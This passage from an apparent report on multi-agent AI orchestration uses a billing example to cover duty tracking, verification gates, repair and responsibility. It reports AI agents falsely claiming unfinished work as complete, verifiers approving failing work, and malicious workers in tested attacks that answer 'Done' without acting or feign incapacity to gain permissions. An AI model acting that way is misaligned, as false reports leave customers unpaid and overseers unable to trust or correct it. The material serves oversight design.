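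These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the planner acts on the 24 honest reports. If the workers completed the other 970 duties, the company's records list 973 duties as done, including three that are not. Someone checking those records at random would find about one hidden failure in every 324, which helps explain why such failures can last so long.

It is tempting to replace the invented rates with measured ones. Using the 75.8% from AppWorld for false reports and the 49.4% of failing work that TeamBench's verifiers approved would give 30 × 0.758 × 0.494, or about 11 hidden duties. Using the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for explicit errors would give none. Neither answer means much, because each rate is a share of something different:

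- AppWorld's 75.8% is a share of failed runs in which the agent recorded a status.
- The 10% to 25% from Sethi and colleagues is a share of responses after a tool returned nothing usable.
- The 6% to 26% from Kaynar and colleagues is a share of runs with a deliberate fault, many of which the agent still completed correctly.
- TeamBench's 49.4% is a share of failing work on which the verifier gave a verdict.

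The calculation requires the share of mismatched duties that workers falsely report as done, and the share of those false reports that the verifier accepts. A verifier's average acceptance rate for failing work can be a bad substitute for the second share. Suppose 80 pieces of work were done badly, 20 were never done, and the verifier accepts 50 of the 100. It might accept 48 of the bad ones and 2 of the undone ones, or 30 of the bad ones and all 20 of the undone ones. The average is 50% in both cases, but in the first the verifier would accept a tenth of the six false reports, hiding 0.6 duties on average, and in the second it would accept all six.

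The errors are also likely to be related. Confident messages make false reports more convincing, and they misled the judges in the June study most easily. If the verifier runs on the same model as the worker or reads only the worker's summary, it may miss the same things. Multiplying two averages ignores this and could underestimate the number of hidden duties.

The company can get better numbers by testing a copy of its own system. It could remove the cashier's posting tool, send through a few hundred refunds, and count how many the cashier reports as posted, how many of those the verifier accepts, and how many the manager sees as complete. It should also run the same refunds with the tool in place to find out how often the cashier reports a failure that didn't happen.

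## Detecting and repairing a lost duty during a run

The billing company can test a copy of the system to learn how often its cashier reports refunds that it never posted, but not whether it posted this customer's $40 refund. To know that, the orchestrating program has to track each duty while the job runs. It also needs a sensible response when it finds a duty left undone, because a careless repair can break correct work or give an agent a permission that the designer withheld.

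### From open to closed

The program keeps one entry for each duty, in a place where neither the planner nor the workers can edit it. For the refund, it would do the following:

1. Open an entry before the planner assigns the refund, and write down the result the job requires: a $40 credit on this customer's account.
2. Ask the chosen worker to accept or refuse, and compare the answer with the capability record.
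3. Watch for progress, and return the duty to the planner if the work stalls or passes its deadline.
4. Read the ledger to see whether the credit exists.
5. Close the entry only if it does, and keep the job open while any entry is open.

In the simulated company, an open entry would have helped the agent that asked a tester for work too early and never asked again. Another run in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* shows why the program should check the result as well as the attempt. A developer agent created a checklist file itself and then gave the same step to the tester, whose attempt failed because the file already existed. The program would have found the file if it had checked the result, although the company might still care that the wrong agent had made it.

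A worker may accept a duty and then never start it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a worker that used up all its attempts on every run. The system's list of allowed settings left out one that the agent's program needed to start properly, so the program exited without doing anything. In the log, however, the worker appeared to have tried four times and failed. Someone reading it would have looked for a better worker instead of fixing the missing permission.

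### Telling progress from activity

A program that watches only for errors will miss many stalled duties. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studies a production platform on which agents build, test and repair software from written requirements. The platform's engineers logged 147 incidents as they diagnosed them and identified 81 separate runs. For most incidents, they confirmed the cause by undoing the fix and seeing the failure return.

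Agents most often failed by repeating successful calls that no longer changed anything. One verifier successfully made the same call 54 times in 11 minutes, stopping only when a person ended the run. The platform now intervenes after four identical calls, or after four turns in which the agent changes nothing and gets no new information. Rereading a file counts as new information only if its contents have changed.

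A measure of progress can be wrong. An earlier version of the platform judged progress by comparing the name of the failing check from one repair round to the next. That name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the platform declared every repair of this kind stalled in the third round. It stopped repairing one component that had gone from crashing, to failing five tests, to failing two, even though a single missing entry in a data table caused both remaining failures. The run had reached six working components out of six but ended with three.

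After the engineers changed the measure, repairs that were improving could continue. In one run of almost five hours, the detector raised 23 stall warnings without stopping any component that was still improving. A deadline is probably enough for posting a refund, which takes one call, but a duty such as repairing a program needs a measure that reflects changes in the work.

### Attempts, effects and accepted progress

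When the cashier finally calls the posting tool, the program should record three separate facts:

| Record | For the refund |
|---|---|
| Attempted call | The cashier sent the request, and the ledger replied "accepted" |
| Evidence of the effect | The ledger, read afterwards, contains a $40 credit from that request |
| Accepted progress | The refund counts as posted, so the clerk may write to the customer |

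*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps these records separate for agents that control physical devices. A device can acknowledge a command without carrying it out, or carry out a command whose reply never arrives. A condition can also stop holding after the system checks it.

Their main example is a robot that picks up an object, opens a cabinet, puts the object inside and closes the door. If the agent asks to repeat a step, the right answer depends on what the records show:

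| What the records show | What the system allows |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to open the cabinet, and a reading shows it still closed | Another attempt, if the rules for that device permit one |
| The cabinet opened, but something closed it later | Opening it again, which doesn't count as a retry |
| The agent tried to put the object inside, and no evidence shows whether it worked | Looking again or stopping |
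| The cabinet is still open | No second attempt to open it |

A single "done" or "not done" field would not distinguish between the first three cases, and a repeat in the third case could duplicate physical work.

The third case is the dangerous one for refunds. If the connection drops before the ledger replies to the cashier, the refund may or may not have gone through, and if nobody can read the ledger, the program can't tell which. It has to resend the refund at some point, or a customer whose refund failed would never get the money. But if the first refund did go through, the customer would then receive $80.

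Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that no program with only that information can guarantee at once that it never reports a false completion, never repeats the action, and always finishes eventually. The company has to supply something more, such as read access to the ledger or a request number that lets the ledger ignore duplicates.

The planner can revise its plan in ADF-EA, but it can't remove a required duty or regain retries that it has already used. Let G be the set of required duties, P the progress that current evidence supports, and U the set of unresolved outcomes and conditions. The system accepts a claim of completion only if:

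P covers every duty in G, and U = ∅

It also waits for any action still under way that could undo the result.

Li and colleagues compared the system with their own versions of two published methods for checking tool calls, and with no checks. They used 17 simulated situations, most of which had faults such as missing or outdated evidence. An agent could properly finish the task in 14 of the 17.

| | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | No checks |
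|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished with valid evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Claimed completion with the goal unmet (of 17) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Improperly repeated actions | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

ADF-EA's developers chose these scripted requests, and no language model took part. In a separate test with five agent frameworks, agents without ADF-EA made 50 calls to unavailable devices. ADF-EA blocked all such calls, and the agents still finished all 50 tasks they were allowed to finish.

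A system that refuses to guess whether a step succeeded can leave a task unfinished. In three simulated household runs, the agent put the object away, but the system never received evidence that it had. The system blocked the agent's attempts to repeat the step, and the agent eventually stopped with the door open and the task unfinished. For a refund, stopping is better than guessing, because a person can check the ledger and settle the matter in a minute.

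### A check that the worker can't influence

Someone or something has to judge the evidence, and a judge that relies on the worker's own account adds little. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the judge a gate and consider it independent only if it meets three conditions:

- The gate and the worker are separate.
- The gate doesn't read the worker's account of what it did.
- The worker can't change the gate's code.

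A language model that reads the clerk's final message fails the second condition, no matter how sceptical it is told to be. A short program that looks up the customer's account in the ledger can meet all three conditions. In their design, a duty can be marked "done" only after a gate has passed it, and the worker's claim to have finished does not affect that decision.

The gate can also reject the work or report that it couldn't judge it. Which it should do depends on whose file is at fault. If the clerk's draft is unreadable, the gate should reject it and let the clerk try again. If the gate's own list of account numbers is missing, nothing the clerk does will help, so the run should stop. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule, 24 of their checking programs reported that they couldn't judge the work when the worker's file was empty or broken, so the run ended when the worker should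 have had another attempt.

An independent gate can still check the wrong thing. One of their gates checked a set of accounts by confirming that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so a worker could pass by deleting every transaction. The billing company would make the same mistake if its gate confirmed only that no approved corrections were waiting. The clerk could pass by deleting the draft, so the gate has to check for the $40 credit itself.

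A gate can also fail by checking a value the worker chose. If it searched for anything labelled "refund, $40", it would pass the clerk's extra draft, because the clerk wrote the label.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own published collection that passed when the thing to be checked was missing. After they repaired the gates, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work got through. But they had used those same pieces to guide the repairs, and when they damaged the work in new ways, 23.3% of it passed. A closed entry therefore shows that a gate accepted the work, but the company still has to find out how often its gates are wrong.

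### When a check blocks correct work

Gates can also reject good work, and a worker that can't get past a faulty gate has in effect lost a capability. Shaikh and colleagues describe twelve such incidents. In each, a component failed permanently or ran out of recovery attempts, although the engineers later confirmed that the work was correct.

The most damaging case began with a wrong diagnosis. When a component had a defect, the platform picked out the files that were probably responsible and let the repairing agent read and write only those. The defect was in another file, which the agent couldn't open. The agent spent 107 turns on the repair without getting any change accepted, and the platform lost the component. The agent had the right duty and the necessary skill, but the restriction, which was meant to help, had taken away the access it needed.

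Other incidents had more ordinary causes:

| What happened | Cost | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A gate rejected a standard way of writing a class | 16 rejected changes in four services | The framework's own manual recommends it |
| A test couldn't log in to the finished services | Six rounds of repair in about an hour | The test knew only one way to log in, and the services correctly refused it |
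| A final check failed a run that the verifier had approved | The whole run | It demanded records that this type of run never produces |
| The platform refused an agent's evidence in an appeal | Three genuine quotations rejected | It searched only the file that the agent had named |

In such cases the agent typically does what the gate requires, gets the same refusal, and repeats this until its budget runs out. More attempts or a better model won't help.

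Wrongly accepting an appeal can do even more damage. The platform lets agents appeal when they think a gate is mistaken. In one appeal, the agent had diagnosed the problem correctly, but the platform compared the diagnosis with the wrong file and accepted the appeal on that basis. That decision removed every remaining way to repair the component.

Li and colleagues ran into a small version of the same problem when they tried ADF-EA on six new arrangements of tasks. ADF-EA did not start one of them because it required some action to bring about a condition that already held. The three simpler methods completed that one.

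### Repairs sent to the wrong place

Correctly detecting a failure can still lead to damage if the repair goes to the wrong agent. When a test of the whole product failed, the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied used to reopen every component that listed the tested scenario as one of its own. In one incident, two components had caused the failure, but the platform reopened five. The agents responsible for the other three edited working code and made it worse.

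In another incident, a test failed while waiting for one service, but the platform sent the repair to two others that merely mentioned the scenario, and never to the service at fault. The agent assigned a third repair was given a list of suspect files that it wasn't allowed to change. That repair took 71 minutes and 943 tool calls, 451 of which only read or searched files.

The same problem could affect the billing team. If the program responds to a missing refund by telling every agent to fix the customer's bill, the clerk may draft a second correction to an account that was already right, and the reviewer might then approve it.

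### What the platform's builders changed

Four of the remedies Shaikh and colleagues propose deal with wrongful refusals and misdirected repairs. Three of them were in use by the time of the study in August 2026.

Every time the platform starts up, it now tests its 13 gates on samples that the engineers have confirmed are correct. If any gate rejects one, the platform won't start. The engineers also damage each sample to make sure that the gate can reject faulty work. The test takes about 36 milliseconds. The study doesn't count wrongful refusals before and after the test was introduced, so the test's benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

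The platform also now lets a repairing agent into a file the agent owns after refusing it access twice, on the assumption that the platform's diagnosis was probably wrong. This happened five times in one run, and the platform had lost a component the day before because of one of those files.

The platform now decides where a repair should go by following a piece of work through checkpoints and looking for the first one it can't confirm. The component responsible for that step gets the repair. If the evidence is unclear, the platform doesn't rule out any component. In one case, this reduced the number of reopened components from five to two, though the kind of failure that prompted the change hasn't yet recurred in live use.

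For the billing team, the checkpoints could be the five duties. If the ledger contains an approved correction but no credit, posting is the first missing step, and the repair should go to whoever can post. Nobody in the original team can, so finding the missing step also shows that the team lacks the capability to post.

The fourth remedy has not been implemented. Shaikh and colleagues want the platform to distinguish four reasons for stopping an agent: it is repeating finished work, it has stalled, it has used up its budget, or a gate has rejected its work. The platform still reports the first three as one fatal result, even though stopping duplicate work is correct behavior. A billing program with a single "refused" status would have a similar problem, because a refund already posted to the ledger needs no action, while one that the cashier lacks permission to post needs a different agent.

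All of this comes from one platform, and the people who built it made the diagnoses. There was no controlled comparison, and the platform was changing in other ways while the remedies came into use. The engineers recorded the failures that seemed worth writing down, so twelve out of 147 isn't a rate of wrongful blocking. The platform also has an unusual number of gates, so it has more chances to block good work than a looser system. The study is good evidence of these failures and their consequences, but it can't show how much the remedies help, and it doesn't claim to.

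### Choosing a repair

Once the program knows that the refund is missing and which step failed, it has five options:

| Repair | When it fits | In the billing team |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute | Another agent can perform the duty | Move the refund from the clerk to the cashier |
| Split | Several agents can perform it together | Let the investigator find the address and the clerk send the letter |
| Grant a narrow, temporary permission | No agent can perform it, but an existing rule allows a grant | Let one agent post one $40 refund to this account |
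| Ask a person | The repair needs authority that the system lacks | Have the manager post the refund or approve a grant |
| Stop openly | Nothing else is allowed, or the budget has run out | End the job with the status "refund not posted" |

It makes sense to try them roughly in this order, because rerouting and splitting don't give any agent a new permission. Before choosing, the program should repeat the pre-run checks, treating the finished duties as fixed. This rules out the clerk and the reviewer for posting this refund.

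Rerouting work to a substitute agent helps only if the substitute can do it. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends an ordered list of substitutes for each critical agent. It warns that teams often never test these substitutes and discover the gaps during an emergency. It also notes that average cost and quality figures can hide cases where work went to an agent without the right capabilities.

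Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, show how a planner can make such repairs without exceeding what the user has allowed. The user first chooses the capabilities that a task may use. For each step, the planner then picks an agent A and a set of capabilities C, which must satisfy:

C ⊆ what A offers, and C ⊆ what the user allowed

If a step fails, the planner can change only unfinished work, using seven permitted operations. It can rerun a step, reword its instructions, change its capabilities, give it to another agent, add a step, remove one, or change which earlier results a step receives. The system checks the whole revised plan before accepting it.

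A worker that fails must choose a reason from a fixed list, such as "capability not granted" or "endpoint access denied", and the planner sees only that reason. This keeps a hijacked worker from slipping instructions into its report. The fixes listed for a missing capability are, in order, to change the step's capabilities, try another agent, or add a step that converts the material into something the worker can use.

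If the repair needs a capability that the user hasn't allowed, the system asks the user for permission. Approval applies only to that step and that agent, and it lapses if the planner moves the step to another agent. If the user refuses, the planner can't propose the same repair again for that failure.

Kaer also routes every tool call through a gateway. If the gateway refuses a call, it marks the step as failed, even if the worker reports success. That would expose a clerk that tried to post a refund and hid the refusal, but not the clerk in the original example, which wrote a draft and never tried to post anything.

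Mallick and colleagues tested the system on 14 tasks that need a change of plan partway through. They ran each one five times with honest agents, and ran 820 more trials in which one agent was malicious. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | Tasks completed with honest agents | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% |
| ControlValve (fixes its rules before the run) | 54.3% | 69.8% |
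| Magentic-One (no defence) | 91.4% | 35.0% |

The fixed list of reasons makes the planner harder to deceive but also gives it less information. For example, it can be told that a file is missing, but not where the file is, even if the worker has found out. On tasks whose steps or data were unknown at the start, Kaer repaired about half of the failures caused by missing capabilities or inputs.

The system's biggest weakness is that a worker can skip its work unnoticed. The planner changes the plan only after a failure, so a malicious worker that did nothing and answered "Done" succeeded in 34% of trials. This never worked against Magentic-One, whose planner reads every reply. The attacker also succeeded in 23% of the trials where it wanted a step to go to a particular agent, typically by pretending that it couldn't do the work.

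Adding a language model to compare each output with the instructions helped considerably. In trials where the malicious worker always reported success, the number of successful attacks fell to about a quarter. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which often reported faulty work as finished, the number of honest runs that succeeded rose from 29 to 38 out of 70. Reading the ledger would be a stronger check that a refund was made, but many duties leave behind only text for a model to judge.

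Repairs also need a limit for the whole job. Suppose a failed refund can reopen the approval, and a failed approval can reopen the refund. If each duty gets a fresh set of attempts whenever something reopens it, and each has its own repair limit, the two can go on reopening each other forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a single shared limit prevents this. If duty d may have m(d) attempts and the job may have R rounds of repair, the total number of attempts is at most:

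(R + 1) × the sum of m(d) over all duties

With five duties, three attempts at each per round, and two rounds of repair after the first, the billing team can make at most 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attempts. When the program reaches a limit, it should end the job and report the missing step and the reason in the final status, such as "Refund not posted: no agent has permission", so that the manager can act on it.

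### Whether a grant defeats the separation

A serious objection to granting permissions during a run is that if an agent can gain a permission by failing without it, separating the roles only slows an attacker down. Someone who plants an instruction in a customer's letter would only need to make the clerk report that it can't post a payment, instead of making it post one.

Temporary permissions also tend to stay in place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep their memory between tasks, describes "privilege drift", in which a permission granted for one purpose comes to cover another unnoticed. The survey found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire.

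The objection is right about any system in which the planner or the worker decides what to grant. It is weaker if someone sets the limits before the agents read anything an attacker could have written. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which an administrator writes rules that no task may break. At the start of each task, a separate language model reads the user's request and sets stricter limits. It never receives the planner's requests or the refusals, so repeated requests can't cause it to loosen those limits.

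Some details aren't known at that point, so the ceiling can include rules with blanks that the system fills in later. For example, a rule can permit a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account that the system will take from the company's own list of suppliers. An email can influence which supplier gets paid, but it can't add a new account. If an agent needs to go beyond the ceiling, the user can approve a specific call once, but can't override the administrator's rules.

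When tested under attack, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of tasks, depending on the model. None of the attacks succeeded when a person was available to approve calls.

The billing company could write a similar rule in advance, allowing an agent that neither drafted nor approved a correction to post one refund, for the approved amount, to the account on the customer's record. A grant during the run would then only specify the agent, amount and account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends issuing authority only when a specific call needs it, and keeping it separate from the login that identifies the agent. The cashier would then have no authority to move money when it has no refund to post. If no rule covers the case, the program should ask a person.

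By the same reasoning, admitting an agent after two refusals is safe only when the restriction was a guess. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, the agent already owned the file and was locked out only because the platform had guessed wrong about where a defect was. Repeated requests were decent evidence against that guess. The clerk, however, lacks a posting tool because the company decided that the clerk shouldn't move money. If the ledger accepted requests after two refusals, any agent could post a refund by asking three times. A company that wants repeated requests to override some restrictions therefore has to record which ones are guesses and which are decisions.

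## Deciding who is responsible for a duty nobody performed

A company that records which restrictions were deliberate will usually also know who decided on them. That helps when a customer complains. Suppose the original billing team, which has no cashier, closed its job in March, and the customer writes in April, still $40 short. The manager can correct the account in a minute. Working out whose failure it was takes longer, partly because the question can mean four different things:

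1. Which component or person caused the omission?
2. Who had the duty to post the refund, or to make sure that someone did?
3. Who had the power to prevent the omission?
4. Who must answer for it, by explaining, apologising or paying?

In an ordinary office, one person may be the answer to all four questions. If a human cashier can post refunds, agrees to post this one and forgets, there is little doubt about who is responsible. When permissions are split between agents, the questions tend to have different answers.

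### One refund and five candidates

| | Part in causing it | Duty | Power to prevent it | Must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Marked the refund as done | Assign the refund and report the result | Could report that no agent can post | To nobody, in any useful sense |
| Clerk | Hid the omission | Do the work or refuse it | Could refuse | To nobody, in any useful sense |
| Administrator who set the permissions | Left no agent able to post | Depends on the instructions | Could grant the permission or raise the problem | To the company |
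| Framework's maker | None here | Make the framework work as documented | Could supply a check | Only for a defect |
| Company running the team | Put the team to work unchecked | Pay the customer $40 | Could do all of the above except repair the framework | To the customer |

The planner could have reported the problem instead of relying on the clerk's message. The manager can ask it why it didn't, but as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match its internal state. The planner can't make amends either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up a financial stake before starting work and lose it if they fail, but in the billing team the stake would be the company's own money.

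Whether the clerk's message helped cause the missing refund depends on the date. In March, the refund would have been missing whatever the clerk wrote, because nobody on the team could post it. By April, the message was a cause, because an honest refusal would have given the manager a chance to post the refund by hand.

The administrator could have prevented the omission but may not have had a duty to. If the instruction was to keep language models from moving money, the administrator followed it fully, and perhaps nobody had the job of making sure that approved corrections still reached the ledger. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, asks whether responsibility for an omission can be basic or must come from an earlier action that led to it. Nobody asked the administrator to post this refund, so any blame seems to have to come from the earlier choice of permissions.

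*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the usual rule for machines, which can be applied to the framework's maker and the company. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, the person who lit it is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The billing team's framework worked as specified, so under this rule the company is responsible. The OpenCode editor that lost its editing tool was closer to the exploding candle, at least if the manual led developers to expect that the editor's own definition would apply.

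The company also owes the $40, regardless of what went wrong internally. In contract law, a party that delegates its duty usually stays liable unless the other side agrees to release it, and this customer has not done so. Besides paying, the company still has to work out which of its people, if any, did something wrong.

### Many hands and too little control

Governments had trouble assigning responsibility long before AI agents existed. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the result.

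Thompson prefers to assess each person's responsibility separately, asking what the person contributed (the causal criterion) and whether they did so willingly (the volitional criterion). Thompson rejects the shortcuts of holding the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible or holding the group responsible as a whole, arguing that both distort what responsibility means.

In the billing case, the shortcuts would be to blame the manager or "the billing team". Thompson's approach shifts attention from the manager, who acted on a false report, to the administrator, who chose the permissions freely. But Thompson's officials are all people, and two of the participants that mattered here are programs. If programs have no will in the relevant sense, no one can take the blame that would have gone to a careless human clerk.

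Matthias argues that this will happen more and more. On his account, we can justly hold people responsible only if they had enough control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. Machines that learn erode this control. Nobody can tell what a neural network knows by inspecting its connections, and a system that keeps learning in use has to make mistakes to improve. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and they miss an important meeting. Nobody, including the manufacturer, could have predicted this. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. He doesn't expect society to give up these machines, so he concludes that morality and law have to address the gap.

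This argument fits the clerk's false message fairly well. The company didn't write the clerk's behaviour line by line and couldn't have known that it would make this claim on this job. (The fit isn't perfect, because Matthias was most concerned with machines that change while in use, and the clerk's model may stay the same from one job to the next.)

The argument doesn't apply to the missing permission, because a list of permissions is short and explicit, and anyone with access can read it. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older programs built from explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. So the responsibility gap in the refund case covers at most the lie, which the company couldn't have predicted. The company could have known from the list that the permission was missing.

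### Whether a failure can belong to nobody

Even if everyone involved were human and fully in control, it might turn out that none of them was responsible. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

- **Agency:** the person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
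- **Causal contribution:** the person's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome.
- **Avoidance:** the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

Their example of a void is two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. The station and a café are equally likely, and each friend goes to a different one. Both contributed to the missed meeting, but neither is responsible for it, because neither had a choice with a better chance of success.

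Something similar could have happened at the billing company if one engineer had switched off the old software's automatic posting because the new agents would handle refunds, while the administrator had withheld the posting tool because the old software handled them. Each decision would have been sensible if the other person had changed nothing. But the engineer and the administrator could have asked each other, which the friends could no longer do once they had set out. Asking would have made the omission less likely, so the avoidance condition holds for both and there is no void. A stricter reader might say the same about the friends, who could have asked each other a day earlier.

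Braham and van Hees also describe a milder problem, fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is split evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice are both social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for the department hiring a social choice theorist but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

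Their main result is that, for a large class of procedures in which no single person can force every possible outcome, the only way to rule out voids is to allow fragmentation. The proof assumes that people know the relevant facts and gives no weight to job titles, so it doesn't carry over directly to a company where responsibility depends mostly on who knew what and who held which job. It is still a useful warning against looking for one culprit. At the billing company, the administrator may be responsible for leaving every agent unable to post refunds, whoever designed the reporting for letting a false message close the job, and the manager for letting a month pass without anyone looking at the ledger.

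Braham and van Hees are wary of saying that nobody is responsible. Their earlier draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), argues that Thompson and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who had described group decisions with "no hands" behind them, were "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility was lacking in principle.

### How far foresight goes

A company can't excuse itself by pointing out that language models are unpredictable if the gap was foreseeable. The fit test would have revealed the gap before the first job, without anyone having to predict what the planner would write. Because the company could have found the gap so easily, not knowing about it is hardly an excuse.

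Matthias leaves room for this reply in a footnote, where he allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators at all if the manual didn't properly warn of the dangers. By the same reasoning, the company is responsible for starting the team without a check, even if nobody could have known which customer would lose out.

This seems decisive for the original billing team, but it is weaker in some other cases. A planner that invents its own duties may produce one that no designer thought of, although the designer could have made the system stop at any duty it didn't recognise. A permission can also disappear for a reason outside the designer's control. A cashier with every permission it needs may still wrongly report that it posted a refund, and the company can foresee only how often this will happen, not in which cases.

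Matthias thinks a rate is useless for assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee anything about a particular elevator. He is right about blame for a particular refund. But a company that expects three refunds in a thousand to go missing can compare its approved corrections with the ledger every week, and if it doesn't, it is responsible for deciding not to.

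The reply can also be taken too far, because foresight makes people responsible only if they could have acted on it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against "moral crumple zones", arrangements that include a person mainly to absorb the blame. The billing manager would be in one if the company made them sign off every job but gave them no access to the ledger.

### When approvals outrun understanding

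Even a manager who has access may not have time to use it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that this becomes unavoidable as agents produce more work. The paper discusses software development, where agents propose changes, automated tests run, and a person approves the result.

Their argument depends on two terms. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their right to make it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision rests on, what it does and how it might go wrong. For a decision D, there is a responsibility vacuum if:

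Occurred(D), and no entity E has both Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D)

Suppose the billing manager can properly check 20 corrections in an eight-hour day, at 24 minutes each. If the agents produce 200 that need approval, the manager has under two and a half minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once the number of decisions needing approval each day exceeds the number one person can properly check by some factor, checking stops altogether and approval becomes a ritual. The manager's name is still on every approval, even though the manager has looked only at a row of green ticks.

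In their view, adding more automated tests makes this worse. Reading a tick is quicker than reading the work, so busy reviewers read the ticks and over time stop opening the work.

Romanchuk and Bondar collected no data, describe their examples as schematic, and state that their conclusion follows from their assumptions without empirical validation. Much of it does follow, because they assume that someone must approve every decision individually and that nobody is responsible for whole batches. The sudden collapse at τ is harder to accept. A manager facing 200 corrections could check 20 properly and sign the other 180 unread, which would leave a vacuum for only those 180 decisions. Someone would also need to measure whether extra tests really make people read less. The human verifiers in TeamBench approved everything, which is consistent with this account, but there were very few of them.

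The argument doesn't extend directly to work that nobody did, because the definition requires that the decision "occurred", meaning that someone took an irreversible action. In the billing case, nobody took any action on the refund. The amount of work is also irrelevant, because the original team would have failed to post the refund even on its first job, with the manager idle.

Someone did accept the job as complete, and the argument applies to that decision. Romanchuk and Bondar give a typical rule that closes a job when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks are open, and there have been at least two confirmations. The unposted refund could meet all three conditions, since the planner marked it done and the agents would probably give the same answer if asked again. A manager with 200 closed jobs has the authority to reject any of them but lacks the capacity to know which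 ones to reject. Strictly, the definition covers only decisions that are irreversible or bind someone outside the system, but a letter telling the customer that the refund has been made arguably qualifies.

Under an equivalent definition for undone work, a vacuum would exist if a required duty went undone and no entity had both the duty and the means to perform it. The clerk had the duty but lacked the means, while the administrator had the means, or could create them, but may not have had the duty. That is a vacuum if only individuals count as entities. The company had both the duty and the means, so there is no vacuum if a company counts as an entity. The customer can therefore claim from the company, even if no employee had a reason to notice the problem.

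Romanchuk and Bondar offer three solutions: produce less, make someone responsible for batches or whole systems, or let the system decide and treat its mistakes as the organisation's liability. Producing less wouldn't have helped this customer. Accepting liability would get the customer paid, but only after a complaint. Making someone responsible for batches looks best for undone work, because one person who must match each month's approved corrections against the ledger will find a missing credit without understanding every job.

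### What three proposed rules do with a refused duty

Delegation rules could prevent some of these disputes by settling in advance who holds a duty. Three proposals from 2026 partly do this. They differ on whether a duty can pass to an agent that lacks the means to perform it, and on who holds the duty after a refusal.

Tomašev and colleagues come closest to answering both. In their design, the delegating agent must check a worker's capabilities, time, resources and certificates before handing over a task. That should prevent the refund from being assigned to the clerk. But a certificate of skill doesn't grant permission, and the design also cancels a worker's access automatically if its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. A cashier could therefore accept the refund with the right skills and permissions, then lose access halfway through.

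If an agent fails to perform a duty, the duty goes back up the chain of delegation. An agent is accountable for everything it has accepted and can't blame a subcontractor, so the clerk answers to the planner and the planner to the manager. The planner can reassign the work, and a contract can name a backup agent that takes over if the first one misses a deadline. If the failure is critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person.

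One proposal for long chains is a "liability firebreak", a point where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person in charge for fresh authority. Accepting liability means little for a billing planner with no money of its own, unless a company will pay on its behalf. Stopping to ask would work, and the manager would have learned in March that the refund was stuck.

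Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start from the legal idea of delegation, which involves three parties: the delegator who assigns a duty, the delegate who must perform it, and the obligee who is entitled to the result. In the billing case, the obligee is the customer. They then describe six types of delegation, and with each of them an agent can end up with a duty it has no permission to carry out:

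| Type of delegation | What the agent may do | How the refund could get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Anything the delegator may do | The delegator can't post refunds either |
| Scoped | Only certain actions or resources | The scope covers drafts but not posting |
| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds | The condition is false when the refund is due |
| Depth-bounded | Pass the work on a limited number of times | The limit stops the work before it reaches the cashier |
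| Temporal | Act only for a set time | The permission expires before the approval arrives |
| Group | Act only if several parties authorise it | One of them never answers |

Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system grants an agent access, some person has the permission, a chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. The proof doesn't work in reverse, because an agent can be at the end of a valid chain and still lack access to the ledger.

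When the system refuses access, it doesn't settle who holds the duty. It stores relations between users, agents, sessions, scopes and resources, but not duties or the obligee from the legal definition. The chain of relations does lead back to a person, who is the natural one to ask. Following the chain took a median of less than 7 milliseconds in a test with almost 800,000 stored relations.

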